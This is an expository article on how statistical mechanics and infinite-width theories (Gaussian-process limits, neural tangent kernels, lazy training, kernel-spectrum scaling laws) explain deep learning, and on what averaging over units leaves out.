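# Statistical mechanics and infinite-width theories of neural networks: what averaging explains and what it leaves out

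## What disorganized complexity is, and the argument that wide-network theory depends on it

Statistical mechanics is the branch of physics that derives the bulk properties of matter, such as pressure and temperature, from the average behavior of enormous numbers of particles. Since the 1980s physicists have applied its methods to artificial neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers that a computer tunes on examples. Several theories of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, came out of this work or are closely related to it. Many of them describe a network in the limit where each layer has infinitely many units, because the randomness of individual units then averages out and the equations become solvable. Researchers call these infinite-width or wide-network theories.

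Modern networks can have hundreds of billions of parameters, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) calls a theory that tracks them one by one "all but hopeless". It points to the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles but which still describes a real gas with finitely many. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) similarly argues that physicists developed statistical physics to describe large-scale regularities in systems of many interacting parts, and that a neural network is such a system.

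Molecules in a gas don't have specialized roles, but some units in a trained image-recognition network do seem to, such as responding to edges. A theory based on averages over units might miss that structure and so fail to predict much of what the network will do. The vocabulary for this doubt predates deep learning.

### Weaver's three kinds of problem

The mathematician Warren Weaver (1948), in *Science and Complexity*, sorted scientific problems into three kinds. Problems of simplicity involve two variables, or at most three or four. In his example, classical dynamics predicts the path of a single ivory ball on a billiard table. Predicting the motion of two or three balls is harder, and with ten or fifteen the work becomes impractical, although it requires no new principle.

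With millions of balls on a large table, the problem becomes easier again if we ask about averages instead of individual balls. Nobody can trace the history of one ball, but statistical mechanics gives the average number of balls that strike a stretch of rail each second and the average distance a ball rolls between collisions. A system has disorganized complexity when it has very many variables, each "individually erratic, or perhaps totally unknown", but its average properties are orderly. Similarly, a life insurance company doesn't know when a given customer will die, but it can stay solvent by relying on the average frequency of deaths.

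But the statistical methods work only if the balls move "helter-skelter", as Weaver put it. Suppose someone arranges the balls in a row parallel to one rail and starts them all rolling at right angles to the row. The table holds as many balls as before, but they never collide with one another, so the methods no longer apply.

Problems of organized complexity involve a sizable number of factors whose specific interrelations decide the outcome. The number of variables may be moderate or large, but Weaver thought this mattered less than how they interact. His examples include why an evening primrose opens when it does, how a gene expresses itself in the adult organism, and what the price of wheat depends on. He wrote that "something more is needed than the mathematics of averages" to explain the behavior of a labor union. He expected new methods for such problems to take about fifty years to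 develop, and he put some of his hope in electronic computers.

Entropy is the standard measure of disorganized complexity. Organized complexity has no agreed measure, as *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) points out, despite proposals such as "effective complexity" and "thermodynamic depth". Calling a neural network organized therefore settles little, though Li (2022) does call deep networks organized complex systems in a speculative preprint, *Complexity from Adaptive-Symmetries Breaking*. It is more useful to ask when averages over a network's units are reliable, and that requires some notation.

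### A network in symbols

The simplest network of interest has one hidden layer between its input and its output. The input $x$ is a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image. Each of the $n$ units in the hidden layer has its own list of weights $w_i$. It multiplies the inputs by these weights, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function $\phi$. (A common choice of $\phi$, the rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero.) The output is a sum of the units' results, each multiplied by an output weight $a_i$:

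$$f(x;\theta) = s\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $n$ is the width, and $s$ is a scale factor that shrinks as $n$ grows so that the sum doesn't diverge. A deep network has several hidden layers, and the units in each layer take the previous layer's outputs as input.

Training requires a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is. For $P$ examples with inputs $x_\mu$ and correct answers $y_\mu$, it is

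$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\ell\big(f(x_\mu;\theta),\,y_\mu\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the error on one example, for instance the squared difference. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$, with a step size $\eta$ that practitioners call the learning rate. A single number, the seed, fixes the random choices of a run, including the starting weights.

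The numbering of the units doesn't affect $f$. For example, swapping units 3 and 17 along with their weights leaves the function unchanged.

### When averages over units are reliable

By the law of large numbers, the mean of $n$ independent random quantities with the same distribution approaches their expected value as $n$ grows. If each quantity has a finite variance $\sigma^2$, the typical gap between the mean and the expected value is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. By the central limit theorem, this gap is then approximately Gaussian (bell-shaped) for large $n$, whatever the shape of the original distribution.

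Both results apply directly to an untrained network with one hidden layer, since independent random weights make the $n$ terms of the sum independent. With $s = 1/n$ the output settles at a fixed value. With $s = 1/\sqrt{n}$ it stays random, and the central limit theorem makes it Gaussian; Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, set this argument out and extend it to deep networks. (The choice of scale also matters in training, where it helps decide whether a wide network's internal representations barely move, the "lazy" regime, or change substantially, the "rich" one.)

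How much of this depends on independence? Let 10,000 units each have variance 1. If they are independent, their mean has variance 1/10,000 and so a standard deviation of 0.01. Now let every pair of units have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the mean becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}X_i\Big) = \frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}.$$

With $\rho = 0.1$ the standard deviation is about 0.32, and it is still about 0.32 with a million units. The average of ten thousand such units varies about as much as the average of ten independent ones. This is because each unit can be written as a shared part plus an independent part, $X_i = \sqrt{0.1}\,C + \sqrt{0.9}\,E_i$, where $C$ is common to all units and the $E_i$ are independent. Averaging shrinks the contribution of the $E_i$ toward zero but leaves that of $C$ unchanged. Some dependence is harmless, since with ten thousand units a correlation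 of 0.0001 would raise the standard deviation only from 0.01 to 0.014. But a reliable average needs weak dependence as well as many parts, and Weaver's row of parallel balls doesn't have weak dependence.

This problem arises at the second hidden layer of a deep network. All the units there receive the same first-layer results, so in a run where those results happen to be large, the second-layer units tend to take large values together. *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* (2021) describes the terms of the sum as "no longer independent at finite width". They are still exchangeable, meaning that relabelling them doesn't change their joint distribution. By de Finetti's theorem, the members of an infinite exchangeable sequence are independent and identically distributed given the value of some shared random quantity, like $C$ above.

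In an untrained network with Gaussian weights, that shared quantity is an average over the first layer. For a single input it is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \phi(w_i\cdot x)^2$, up to a constant. As the first layer widens, this average converges to a fixed value by the law of large numbers, and the dependence fades. A proof based on this idea requires a central limit theorem for exchangeable sequences. Matthews and colleagues adapted one from a 1958 result, which let them widen all the layers at once instead of one after another. *Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks are Deep Gaussian Processes* (2020) restates the theorem.

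Exchangeable units can differ from one another. The cards in a shuffled deck are all different, but they are exchangeable because every order is equally probable. Gradient descent applies the same rule to every unit in a layer, so units that start out exchangeable remain so throughout training. Some may end up detecting edges and others colors, but which units do which depends on the random seed.

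Physicists use one more term, for quantities that a single large sample is enough to determine. A quantity $Q$ that varies between random instances of a system is self-averaging if its relative variance vanishes as the system grows:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{(\mathbb{E}[Q])^2}\to 0.$$

For a magnet with random impurities, an instance is one sample of the material. For a network, it is one training run with its own seed, and size means width. *Directed polymers and Randomness* classifies self-averaging by how fast the relative variance falls as the system grows. Self-averaging is strong if the relative variance falls as one over the system's size, weak if it falls more slowly, and absent if it stays constant.

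Wiseman and Domany (1995), in *Lack of Self-Averaging in Critical Disordered Systems*, give the usual reason to expect self-averaging, which they credit to Robert Brout. A large sample can be divided into blocks much bigger than the distance over which its parts influence one another. The blocks are then nearly independent, so by the central limit theorem, an average over them varies little from sample to sample. At a critical point, where a material is about to change phase, that distance grows to the size of the sample, which can then no longer be divided into nearly independent blocks. In their simulations of two-dimensional disordered magnets, all the quantities they examined were strongly self-averaging far from the critical point. At the critical point, the magnetization appeared not to self-average, while the energy still did, but more slowly. According to *Rugged free-energy landscapes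 in disordered spin systems* (2011), self-averaging fails throughout the ordered phase of spin glasses, which are magnets whose random couplings pull neighboring atoms in conflicting directions.

So the same system can have some quantities that self-average and others that do not. Even an untrained network with $s = 1/\sqrt{n}$ has both kinds. When $n$ is large, the average $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \phi(w_i\cdot x)\,\phi(w_i\cdot x')$, which measures how similar the hidden layer's responses to two inputs are, is nearly the same for every seed. The variation in the output $f(x;\theta)$ from seed to seed does not shrink as $n$ grows, and theory gives only the output's distribution.

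### The argument

The case for doubting wide-network theories has four premises and a conclusion. Here, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, and feature learning is change in those representations during training.

1. Wide-network theories rest on averages over many interchangeable units.
2. Such averages suffice only where the differences between units do not matter.
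3. Feature learning makes those differences matter.
4. The behavior that people want to predict depends on those differences.

Therefore wide-network theories cannot predict that behavior.

The argument works only if "differences between units" keeps one meaning throughout. Units can differ in kind, as when a third of them detect edges and the rest detect colors. They can also differ individually, as when unit 17 in one run has exact weights that no other unit has. Anyone who defends premise 2 with individual differences and premise 3 with differences in kind is using the phrase in two senses.

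Much in the literature supports premise 1. Wide networks can be described as Gaussian processes, which are random functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. According to *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017), this description "hinges crucially" on the central limit theorem. Simon and colleagues describe the infinite-width limit more generally as one in which a theorist can track the population of neurons and ignore individual neurons. Refuting the premise would require a successful theory of wide networks whose simplicity comes from somewhere else, such as averaging over training examples or over the many coordinates of the input.

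These theories also depend on the assumption that a finite network behaves like a noisy approximation to an infinite one, which Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis. They say it would be false if finite size brought some general benefit that could not be achieved any other way. The four premises do not address this hypothesis, and its failure would be a serious problem for wide-network theories even if the argument were unsound.

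Because premise 2 contains the word "only", it would be refuted by a single description built from averages that correctly predicts a system whose units do different jobs. Insurers do something similar with people by keeping separate mortality tables for different ages, so that their averages account for an important difference between people. Whether a theory of networks can do the same is a mathematical question as much as an empirical one.

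Some work within the field supports premise 3. Simon and colleagues report that in wide networks that learn features, subpopulations of neurons specialize in different features of the data. Huang and Deng compare the onset of feature learning to a transition from a disordered phase to a structured one, and add that whether the change is sharp depends on the model. How to test the premise depends on whether it refers to individual differences between units or to differences in kind. For individual differences, one could replace every trained unit with a fresh draw from the distribution of trained units. If the network still computed the same function, no particular unit would have mattered. For differences in kind, the replacements would have to come from a single featureless distribution with the same mean and spread. If the network still computed the same function after that, it would be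 stronger evidence against the premise.

Premise 4 is hard to assess until someone names the behavior. Simon and colleagues observe that the most lawful quantities in deep learning are aggregates over many weights and samples, and their leading example is the test loss, the error on examples not seen in training. They also concede that a mathematical theory of learning will be too low-level to answer questions of semantic meaning on its own. Correctly predicting a given behavior from quantities that leave out the differences between units would refute the premise for that behavior. Finding the same behavior across random seeds would be weaker evidence against it, because every run might produce units with the same set of roles in a different order. The behavior would then repeat even though it depended on the differences between units. The premise may well hold for a network's answer to one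 odd image and fail for its average error over a million images, in which case the conclusion holds only for the behaviors of which premise 4 is true. The economist Friedrich Hayek later drew a similar distinction between predicting a pattern and predicting its details.

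## Infinitely wide networks whose features stay fixed

The oldest theories of wide networks describe a network before training, or one whose units barely change during training. Their derivations are short enough to show exactly where an average over units comes in, so they are a good place to start checking premise 1.

### From random weights to a Gaussian process

Suppose the network has one hidden layer and scale $s = 1/\sqrt{n}$, every weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and every input has length 1. For several inputs, unit $i$ contributes a list with one value of $a_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x)$ per input, and the lists of different units are independent. The outputs therefore become jointly Gaussian as $n$ grows, by the multidimensional central limit theorem, so the network becomes a Gaussian process. Radford Neal noted this correspondence in the mid-1990s.

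A Gaussian process with zero mean depends only on its covariances, which here are

$$K(x,x') = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x)f(x')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\phi(w\cdot x)\,\phi(w\cdot x')\big].$$

The function $K$ is a kernel: it gives the similarity of two inputs, in this case as a random hidden layer responds to them.

For deeper networks, *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* derives the kernel one layer at a time. Let $z^{(l)}_i(x)$ be the total that unit $i$ in layer $l$ computes before it applies $\phi$, including a random constant called a bias. Let $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ set the variances of the weights and biases. Once the outputs of layer $l$ are known, the totals in layer $l+1$ are exactly Gaussian at any width, because they are sums with Gaussian weights. Their covariance is

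$$\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi\big(z^{(l)}_i(x)\big)\,\phi\big(z^{(l)}_i(x')\big).$$

This average over layer $l$ is the shared quantity that makes the units of the next layer dependent at finite width. As $n$ grows, the law of large numbers replaces it with an expected value, which depends only on the previous layer's kernel:

$$K^{(l+1)}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\;\mathbb{E}_{(u,v)\sim\mathcal{N}(0,K^{(l)})}\big[\phi(u)\,\phi(v)\big].$$

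For rectified linear units the expectation has a closed form. With $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ and no biases, two inputs at an angle $\gamma$ in one layer have similarity $[\sin\gamma + (\pi-\gamma)\cos\gamma]/\pi$ in the next. The similarity of two perpendicular inputs rises from 0 to 0.32 after one layer and 0.49 after two. After very many layers, every pair of inputs has similarity close to 1, so the kernel is useless for telling them apart.

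Anyone who has the kernel can make predictions without training a network. Let $k(x)$ be the list of similarities between a new input and the $P$ training inputs, let $\mathbf{K}$ be the table of similarities among the training inputs, and let $\sigma^2$ be the assumed noise in the answers. Bayes' rule then gives the average prediction

$$\bar f(x) = k(x)^{\top}\,(\mathbf{K}+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,y.$$

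### From gradient descent to kernel regression

In practice people train networks by gradient descent. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, found the kernel that governs this process. Suppose the steps are so small that the weights move continuously, and let the error on each example be half the squared difference. By the chain rule, the output on any input $x$ changes at the rate

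$$\frac{d f(x)}{dt} = -\frac{1}{P}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\Theta_t(x,x_\mu)\,\big(f(x_\mu)-y_\mu\big),\qquad \Theta_t(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_t).$$

$\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. If $\Theta(x,x_\mu)$ is large, correcting the output on example $\mu$ also changes the output on $x$ a lot. The equation is exact at every width but in general hard to solve, because $\Theta_t$ is random at the start and changes as the weights change.

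Large width removes the randomness. For the network with one hidden layer,

$$\Theta(x,x') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\phi(w_i\cdot x)\phi(w_i\cdot x') + a_i^2\,\phi'(w_i\cdot x)\phi'(w_i\cdot x')\,(x\cdot x')\Big],$$

which is another average over independent units, so it converges to a fixed function. Its first term comes from training the output weights and converges to the Gaussian-process kernel. The second comes from training the hidden weights. In deeper networks the same argument, repeated at each layer, gives

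$$\Theta^{(l+1)} = K^{(l+1)} + \Theta^{(l)}\,\dot K^{(l+1)},$$

where $\dot K^{(l+1)}$ is $\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi'(u)\phi'(v)]$ under the same Gaussian.

Whether $\Theta$ also stays fixed during training depends on how far the weights move. Let $n = 10{,}000$, so $1/\sqrt n = 0.01$. The gradient of the output with respect to an output weight $a_i$ is $\phi(w_i\cdot x)/\sqrt n$, or about 0.01. Over a training run that changes the output by about 1, each $a_i$ moves by about 0.01, or one percent of its starting value of about 1. The hidden weights move by a similar amount.

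Each unit's adjustment then changes the output by only $0.01\times 0.01 = 0.0001$. But gradient descent adjusts every unit in the direction that reduces the error, so these 10,000 contributions have the same sign and add up to about 1. With random signs they would add up to about 0.01. Averaging doesn't remove these adjustments, just as it doesn't remove the shared component $C$ of correlated units.

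The curvature of each unit's response contributes much less, about $0.01\times 0.01^2$ per unit and at most about 0.01 in total. The output is therefore nearly linear in the weight changes, and $\Theta$ changes by only about one percent. Jacot and colleagues proved a version of this for deep networks with smooth $\phi$, holding the training time fixed and taking the layer widths to infinity one after another. They called it "somewhat counterintuitive" that the hidden units' responses stop changing as the width grows, since people usually assume that hidden layers exist to learn good representations.

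When $\Theta$ is constant, the training equation is linear and has an explicit solution. The error on the training set splits into components along the eigenvectors of the table of similarities $\boldsymbol\Theta$, and each component decays exponentially at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. (These eigenvalues also determine how fast the test error falls as data grows.) After long training the prediction is

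$$f_\infty(x) = \Theta(x)^{\top}\boldsymbol\Theta^{-1}y + \Big[f_0(x) - \Theta(x)^{\top}\boldsymbol\Theta^{-1}f_0\Big].$$

The first term is kernel regression, a classical method that predicts by weighting the training answers according to similarity. The bracket is what remains of the random starting function $f_0$. It is zero on the training examples but varies from seed to seed elsewhere.

In small experiments, Jacot and colleagues trained networks of width 500 and width 10,000 from ten random starts each. After 200 steps, the kernel had grown visibly in the narrower networks but had hardly changed in the wider ones. When they fitted four points on a circle, even networks only 50 units wide had outputs distributed much as the theory predicts.

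### Lazy training comes from scale

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that this near-linear behavior, which they called lazy training, doesn't require a wide network, or even a neural network. When a model's output is multiplied by a large number $\alpha$, a given change in the weights changes the output $\alpha$ times as much, so the model can fit its targets before the weights have moved far. If the output starts at zero and the training time is fixed, the weights move by an amount proportional to $1/\alpha$, and the gap between the model and its linear approximation shrinks at the same rate.

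They also gave a condition for laziness under squared loss:

$$\kappa = \|f_0-y\|\;\frac{\|\nabla^2 f\|}{\|\nabla f\|^2}\;\ll 1.$$

Here $\|f_0-y\|$ is the distance from the initial output to the target, $\|\nabla f\|$ is how strongly the output responds to the weights, and $\|\nabla^2 f\|$ is how quickly that response changes. For a network with one hidden layer and random starting weights, $\kappa$ is at most of order $1/\sqrt n + 1/(ns)$. With $s = 1/\sqrt n$, both terms vanish as the network widens, so training becomes lazy at infinite width. With $s = 1/n$, the second term stays constant, and the units can keep moving even at infinite width. Theorists call this the mean-field limit.

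A network of 20 units can therefore be lazy. Chizat and colleagues trained one to imitate a teacher network with three hidden units and two-dimensional inputs. The 20 units turned to line up with the teacher's three directions when the starting weights were small, but hardly moved when the starting weights were large. Training loss came close to zero in both cases.

The two kinds of network performed differently on new inputs. In 100 dimensions, with 1,000 training examples and 50 units, the test error rose with the size of the starting weights until it leveled off at exactly the error of the linearized model. As the networks grew wider, they generalized poorly with $s = 1/\sqrt n$, but their test error stayed close to zero with $s = 1/n$.

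### Why a hidden direction is expensive for a fixed kernel

A simpler target shows where this difference comes from. The inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in $d = 100$ dimensions, and the correct answer is $(u\cdot x)^2$ minus its mean, where $u$ is a direction the learner doesn't know. The answer depends on only one number, $u\cdot x$.

With a starting output of zero, kernel regression always predicts a weighted sum of the $P$ functions $\Theta(x,x_1),\dots,\Theta(x,x_P)$. The training answers affect only the weights, so all possible predictions lie in a space of at most $P$ dimensions, which the kernel and the inputs alone determine. But as $u$ ranges over every direction, the possible targets span a space of $(d-1)(d+2)/2 = 5{,}049$ dimensions. No dimension is favored, so on average over $u$ the predictions can capture at most a fraction $P/5{,}049$ of the target's variance.

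With 1,000 examples that is about 20%. The space for the corresponding third-degree target has 171,600 dimensions, so 1,000 examples capture less than 0.6%. The number of examples needed grows roughly as $d^k$ for a target of degree $k$. A linear target ($k=1$) spans only 100 dimensions, so a fixed kernel does not have this disadvantage there.

The direction $u$ has just 100 coordinates. If training turns some of the hidden units toward $u$, the remaining problem is to fit a curve in one variable. Gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find $u$ from a few hundred examples, but Simon and colleagues report in their review that networks that learn features provably need fewer examples than kernel methods on targets of this kind. They also cite Ghorbani and colleagues (2020) and Vyas and colleagues (2022) for the finding that predictions from linearized networks often overestimate how much data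 a real network needs.

The calculation assumes that every direction is equally likely. A kernel biased toward the right targets can do much better, and a network's architecture can supply that bias. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) analyzes infinitely wide convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. When the target depends only on small neighborhoods of the input, the kernels of these networks avoid the usual explosion in the number of training examples needed as the input dimension grows.

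### Kernels against trained networks on images

On real data, the comparison depends on the architecture. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* compared the Gaussian-process prediction with fully connected networks, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. The best kernel slightly beat the best trained network on both MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). Chizat and colleagues widened two standard convolutional architectures, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, and multiplied the output by $10^7$ to force lazy training.

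| Task and architecture | Kernel or lazy network, test accuracy | Ordinary trained network, test accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected (50,000 examples) | 98.8% | 98.6% | *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected (45,000 examples) | 55.7% | 53.1% | *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 61.7% | 89.7% | Chizat and colleagues |
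| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 56.7% | 91.0% | Chizat and colleagues |

The last two rows overstate how much fixed features reduce accuracy. The lazy networks reached only 61% and 55% accuracy on their own training data, so gradient descent had not fit that data, probably because some eigenvalues of the kernel were so small that training was extremely slow along the corresponding directions. Chizat and colleagues also quote 84.2% for a method with random, unlearned features, and 77.4% for a linearized convolutional network with a specially designed architecture.

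Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, ran the most careful comparison. They computed each infinite-width kernel exactly and compared it with a finite network of the same architecture, trained on CIFAR-10 with squared loss and a small learning rate. Then they changed one training practice at a time. The fully connected networks had three layers of 2,048 units, and the convolutional ones had eight layers of 512 channels.

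Infinitely wide fully connected networks outperformed finite ones, even when the finite networks were trained with a large learning rate, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or early stopping. The finite networks matched them only when the predictions of several were averaged. Each finite network had done worse mainly because it kept some randomness from its starting weights, so the comparison provides little evidence about the value of learned features.

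The results for convolutional networks depended on how the last layer handled positions in the image. If it kept them separate, the kernel beat the basic finite network, but combining weight decay with early stopping raised the finite network's accuracy by 10 to 15 points, enough to overtake the kernel. If it averaged over them, even the basic finite network beat the kernel, although careful preprocessing of the images brought the kernel within one or two points. Large learning rates and weight decay, both common in practice, made finite networks behave differently from kernels even at large widths.

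Lee and colleagues also found that the Gaussian-process kernel usually gave better predictions than the NTK. The Gaussian-process kernel corresponds to training only the last layer, while the NTK also includes the small, coordinated adjustments in all the layers below. Those adjustments help a lazy network fit its training data, but in these experiments they usually didn't improve its predictions.

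All these experiments used small images and networks that are tiny by current standards. They show that a fixed kernel can match a trained network when the architecture is plain or the kernel suits the data. We can't infer from them how large the gap between a fixed kernel and a trained network would be for a modern language model trained from scratch.

### Aitchison's argument, and a reply from fine-tuning

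*Why bigger is not always better* (Aitchison, 2019) argues that infinite Bayesian networks have a more basic limitation than the accuracy problems discussed so far. They can't learn representations at all, because their kernel depends only on choices made before seeing any data, such as the depth and the variance of the weights. In the prediction formula for $\bar f(x)$, the training answers $y$ appear only as the last factor and never affect the similarities $k(x)$ and $\mathbf{K}$.

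In a finite network, the average that defines the similarity of two inputs varies with the random weights. Conditioning on data therefore favors weights that produce similarities that fit the answers. At infinite width, the average is the same for every draw of the weights, so conditioning on data can't change the similarities. The law of large numbers thus makes the theory solvable but also removes representation learning. Aitchison gives a two-layer example in which a finite network's flexibility helps when the model doesn't match the data. He also shows that inserting a narrow layer, called a bottleneck, into an otherwise infinite network can restore this flexibility.

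The argument is sound for the assumed scaling. The experiments with fully connected networks show that the absence of feature learning can be harmless on a particular task, but infinitely wide networks still don't learn features under this scaling.

A better reply is that a fixed kernel may be enough once a network has already learned its features. Developers usually train a language model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by training it a little further on a narrower task. Simon and colleagues cite Malladi and colleagues (2023) and Ren and Sutherland (2025) as evidence that fine-tuning is close to linear in the weights. If so, the equations of lazy training apply to fine-tuning, with the kernel formed from the pretrained model's gradients. Such a kernel can favor the right directions from the start, as Favero's convolutional kernels do, so the count of 5,049 dimensions doesn't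 limit it.

But this kernel contains whatever the network learned in pretraining, so a researcher has to compute it from the pretrained model's weights rather than from the infinite-width recursion. Near-linear fine-tuning therefore supports linearization as a description of the last stage of training, but it doesn't explain where the useful features came from.

### How far premise 1 holds here

Premise 1 is right about both the Gaussian-process limit and the infinite-width NTK. The Gaussian-process limit relies on the central limit theorem for the output, and both rely on the law of large numbers to make the kernels the same for every seed. In a very wide lazy network, the part of the output that training adds doesn't depend on any particular unit, because it is an average of many small adjustments. Replacing every unit with a fresh draw from the distribution of trained units would preserve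 that part and change only the random starting function.

Linearization, however, doesn't require averaging over units. A 20-unit network with a large output scale is lazy, and a fine-tuned language model may be nearly lazy, although a theorist couldn't calculate either one's kernel by averaging over random units. The bound for the hidden direction doesn't depend on width either, because it holds for any kernel chosen before seeing the answers.

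The theories in this family fail to describe feature learning because infinite width keeps the features fixed when $s = 1/\sqrt n$. But whether the features stay fixed depends on the scale of the output as well as the number of units, so this failure doesn't show that a theory built on averages must have fixed features.

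## Deriving scaling exponents from the spectrum of the data

A network's test loss often falls as a power of the number of training examples, the number of parameters or the training time. Researchers call these relationships neural scaling laws and call the power the scaling exponent. Developers usually fit the exponent to a series of small training runs, then extrapolate to decide how large a model to train and on how much data. For a fixed kernel, theorists can instead calculate the exponent from the kernel's eigenvalues before any training.

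### How a data set fixes a kernel's eigenvalues

If we multiply a kernel by a function of one input and average over the data, we usually get a different function. For a special set of functions $\psi_k$, the modes, we get the same function back, multiplied by a number:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[K(x,x')\,\psi_k(x')\big] = \lambda_k\,\psi_k(x).$$

The numbers $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues, and the list of them from largest to smallest is the spectrum. The modes are uncorrelated over the data, and we can write a target as a weighted sum of them, $y(x) = \sum_k c_k\psi_k(x)$. The target's power in mode $k$ is $c_k^2$. Kernel regression needs more examples to learn modes with smaller eigenvalues.

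Because the average runs over the inputs, the same kernel has different spectra on different data. For the simplest kernel, $x\cdot x'$, the eigenvalues are the variances of centered inputs along their principal directions. Neighboring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar brightness, so a few smooth patterns carry most of the variance and fine details carry little. In random static, every direction has the same variance, so all the eigenvalues are equal. The hidden direction on the sphere was so hard to learn for a similar reason. The 5,049 dimensions of possible targets all share one eigenvalue, so nothing in the kernel distinguishes the right one from the rest.

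To estimate the large eigenvalues for a real data set, one can compute the matrix of similarities among $P$ inputs and divide its eigenvalues by $P$. For natural data, these estimates often lie close to a power law.

### The learning curve without noise

Suppose that $\lambda_k$ falls as $k^{-b}$ and the target's power $c_k^2$ falls as $k^{-a}$, with $a$ and $b$ both greater than 1, and that the answers contain no noise. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, derive equations for a more general model. For long training and unlimited model size, these leave a fraction $\kappa/(\kappa+\lambda_k)$ of each mode unlearned. The number of examples determines the threshold $\kappa$, and the threshold determines the error up to a constant factor:

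$$P = \sum_k \frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\kappa},\qquad E(P)\;\propto\;\sum_k c_k^2\left(\frac{\kappa}{\kappa+\lambda_k}\right)^2.$$

Each term of the first sum is the learned fraction of one mode, so with $P$ examples the learned fractions can add up to $P$. For a power-law spectrum, $\kappa$ is proportional to $P^{-b}$, and the boundary between learned and unlearned modes is at a mode number proportional to $P$. With $b = 1.5$ and 1,000 examples, the boundary is near mode 410. About 3% of mode 41 remains unlearned, compared with about 97% of mode 4,100.

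The error has two parts. Modes far beyond the boundary are almost entirely unlearned, and they contribute about $\sum_{k>P}k^{-a}$, which is proportional to $P^{-(a-1)}$. Modes far below the boundary keep a small unlearned fraction of about $(k/P)^b$, so they contribute

$$P^{-2b}\sum_{k<P}k^{\,2b-a}.$$

If $a < 2b+1$, the terms near $k = P$ dominate this sum, and the contribution is again proportional to $P^{-(a-1)}$. If $a > 2b+1$, the first few modes dominate, and the contribution is proportional to $P^{-2b}$. At large $P$ the slower decay wins, so

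$$E(P)\;\propto\;P^{-\min(a-1,\,2b)}.$$

For example, let $a = 1.3$ and $b = 1.5$. The exponent is then 0.3, the smaller of 0.3 and 3. Halving the error takes $2^{1/0.3}\approx 10$ times as much data, and reducing it to a tenth takes about 2,150 times as much.

With unlimited model size, this calculation averages over training examples rather than units. In the full model, Bordelon and colleagues treat both the training set and the random features as disorder, like the impurities in a magnet. The loss self-averages. Its variance across random draws falls as $1/P + 1/N$ for $P$ examples and model size $N$, so a single large run closely follows the average curve. Premise 1 of the argument against wide-network theories, that they rest on averages over many interchangeable units, is at most half right for learning curves.

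### Exponents from noise and exponents from the data

In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) describe two cases of what they call variance-limited scaling. When model size is fixed and the data grow, the loss approaches its infinite-data value with a gap proportional to one over the number of examples. When the data are fixed and the network gets wider, the loss approaches its infinite-width value with a gap proportional to one over the width. In both cases, the gap comes from random fluctuations whose variance shrinks as the data or width grows. The exponent is 1 for any task, as long as the infinite limit exists and the loss is smooth near it. Their experiments found exponents close to 1 for several architectures, data sets and losses, using models with only about 1,000 parameters when they varied the amount of data and data sets of only about 100 examples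 when they varied the width.

In resolution-limited scaling, the other resource is effectively unlimited and the exponent depends on the data. Suppose the inputs lie on a smooth $d$-dimensional surface inside the much larger space of possible inputs. The distance from a new input to the nearest of $P$ training examples is then about $P^{-1/d}$. If the network interpolates linearly between examples, its prediction is off by about the square of that distance, so the squared error is proportional to $P^{-4/d}$. An exponent of 0.3 would correspond to a surface of about 13 dimensions.

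Bahri and colleagues tested this by training networks to imitate other networks whose input dimension they had set, and the exponents closely matched $4/d$. For standard image data sets, where they had to estimate $d$, the relation was less clear. Merging the classes of the CIFAR-100 image set into broader categories left the exponent unchanged, while adding noise to CIFAR-10 images affected it strongly. The exponent therefore seems to depend more on the inputs than on the labels, at least for these tasks.

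The dimension argument and the spectral one are connected, because a smooth kernel's eigenvalues can fall more slowly on a surface with more dimensions. Bahri and colleagues also solved a linear model in which the target's power follows the kernel's spectrum. If the eigenvalues fall as $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the error falls as $P^{-\alpha}$, which matches the formula above with $a = b = 1+\alpha$. Swapping the number of examples and the number of features doesn't change the exponent. The exponents they measured in random-feature networks on downsampled digit images followed the decay of the kernel's spectrum.

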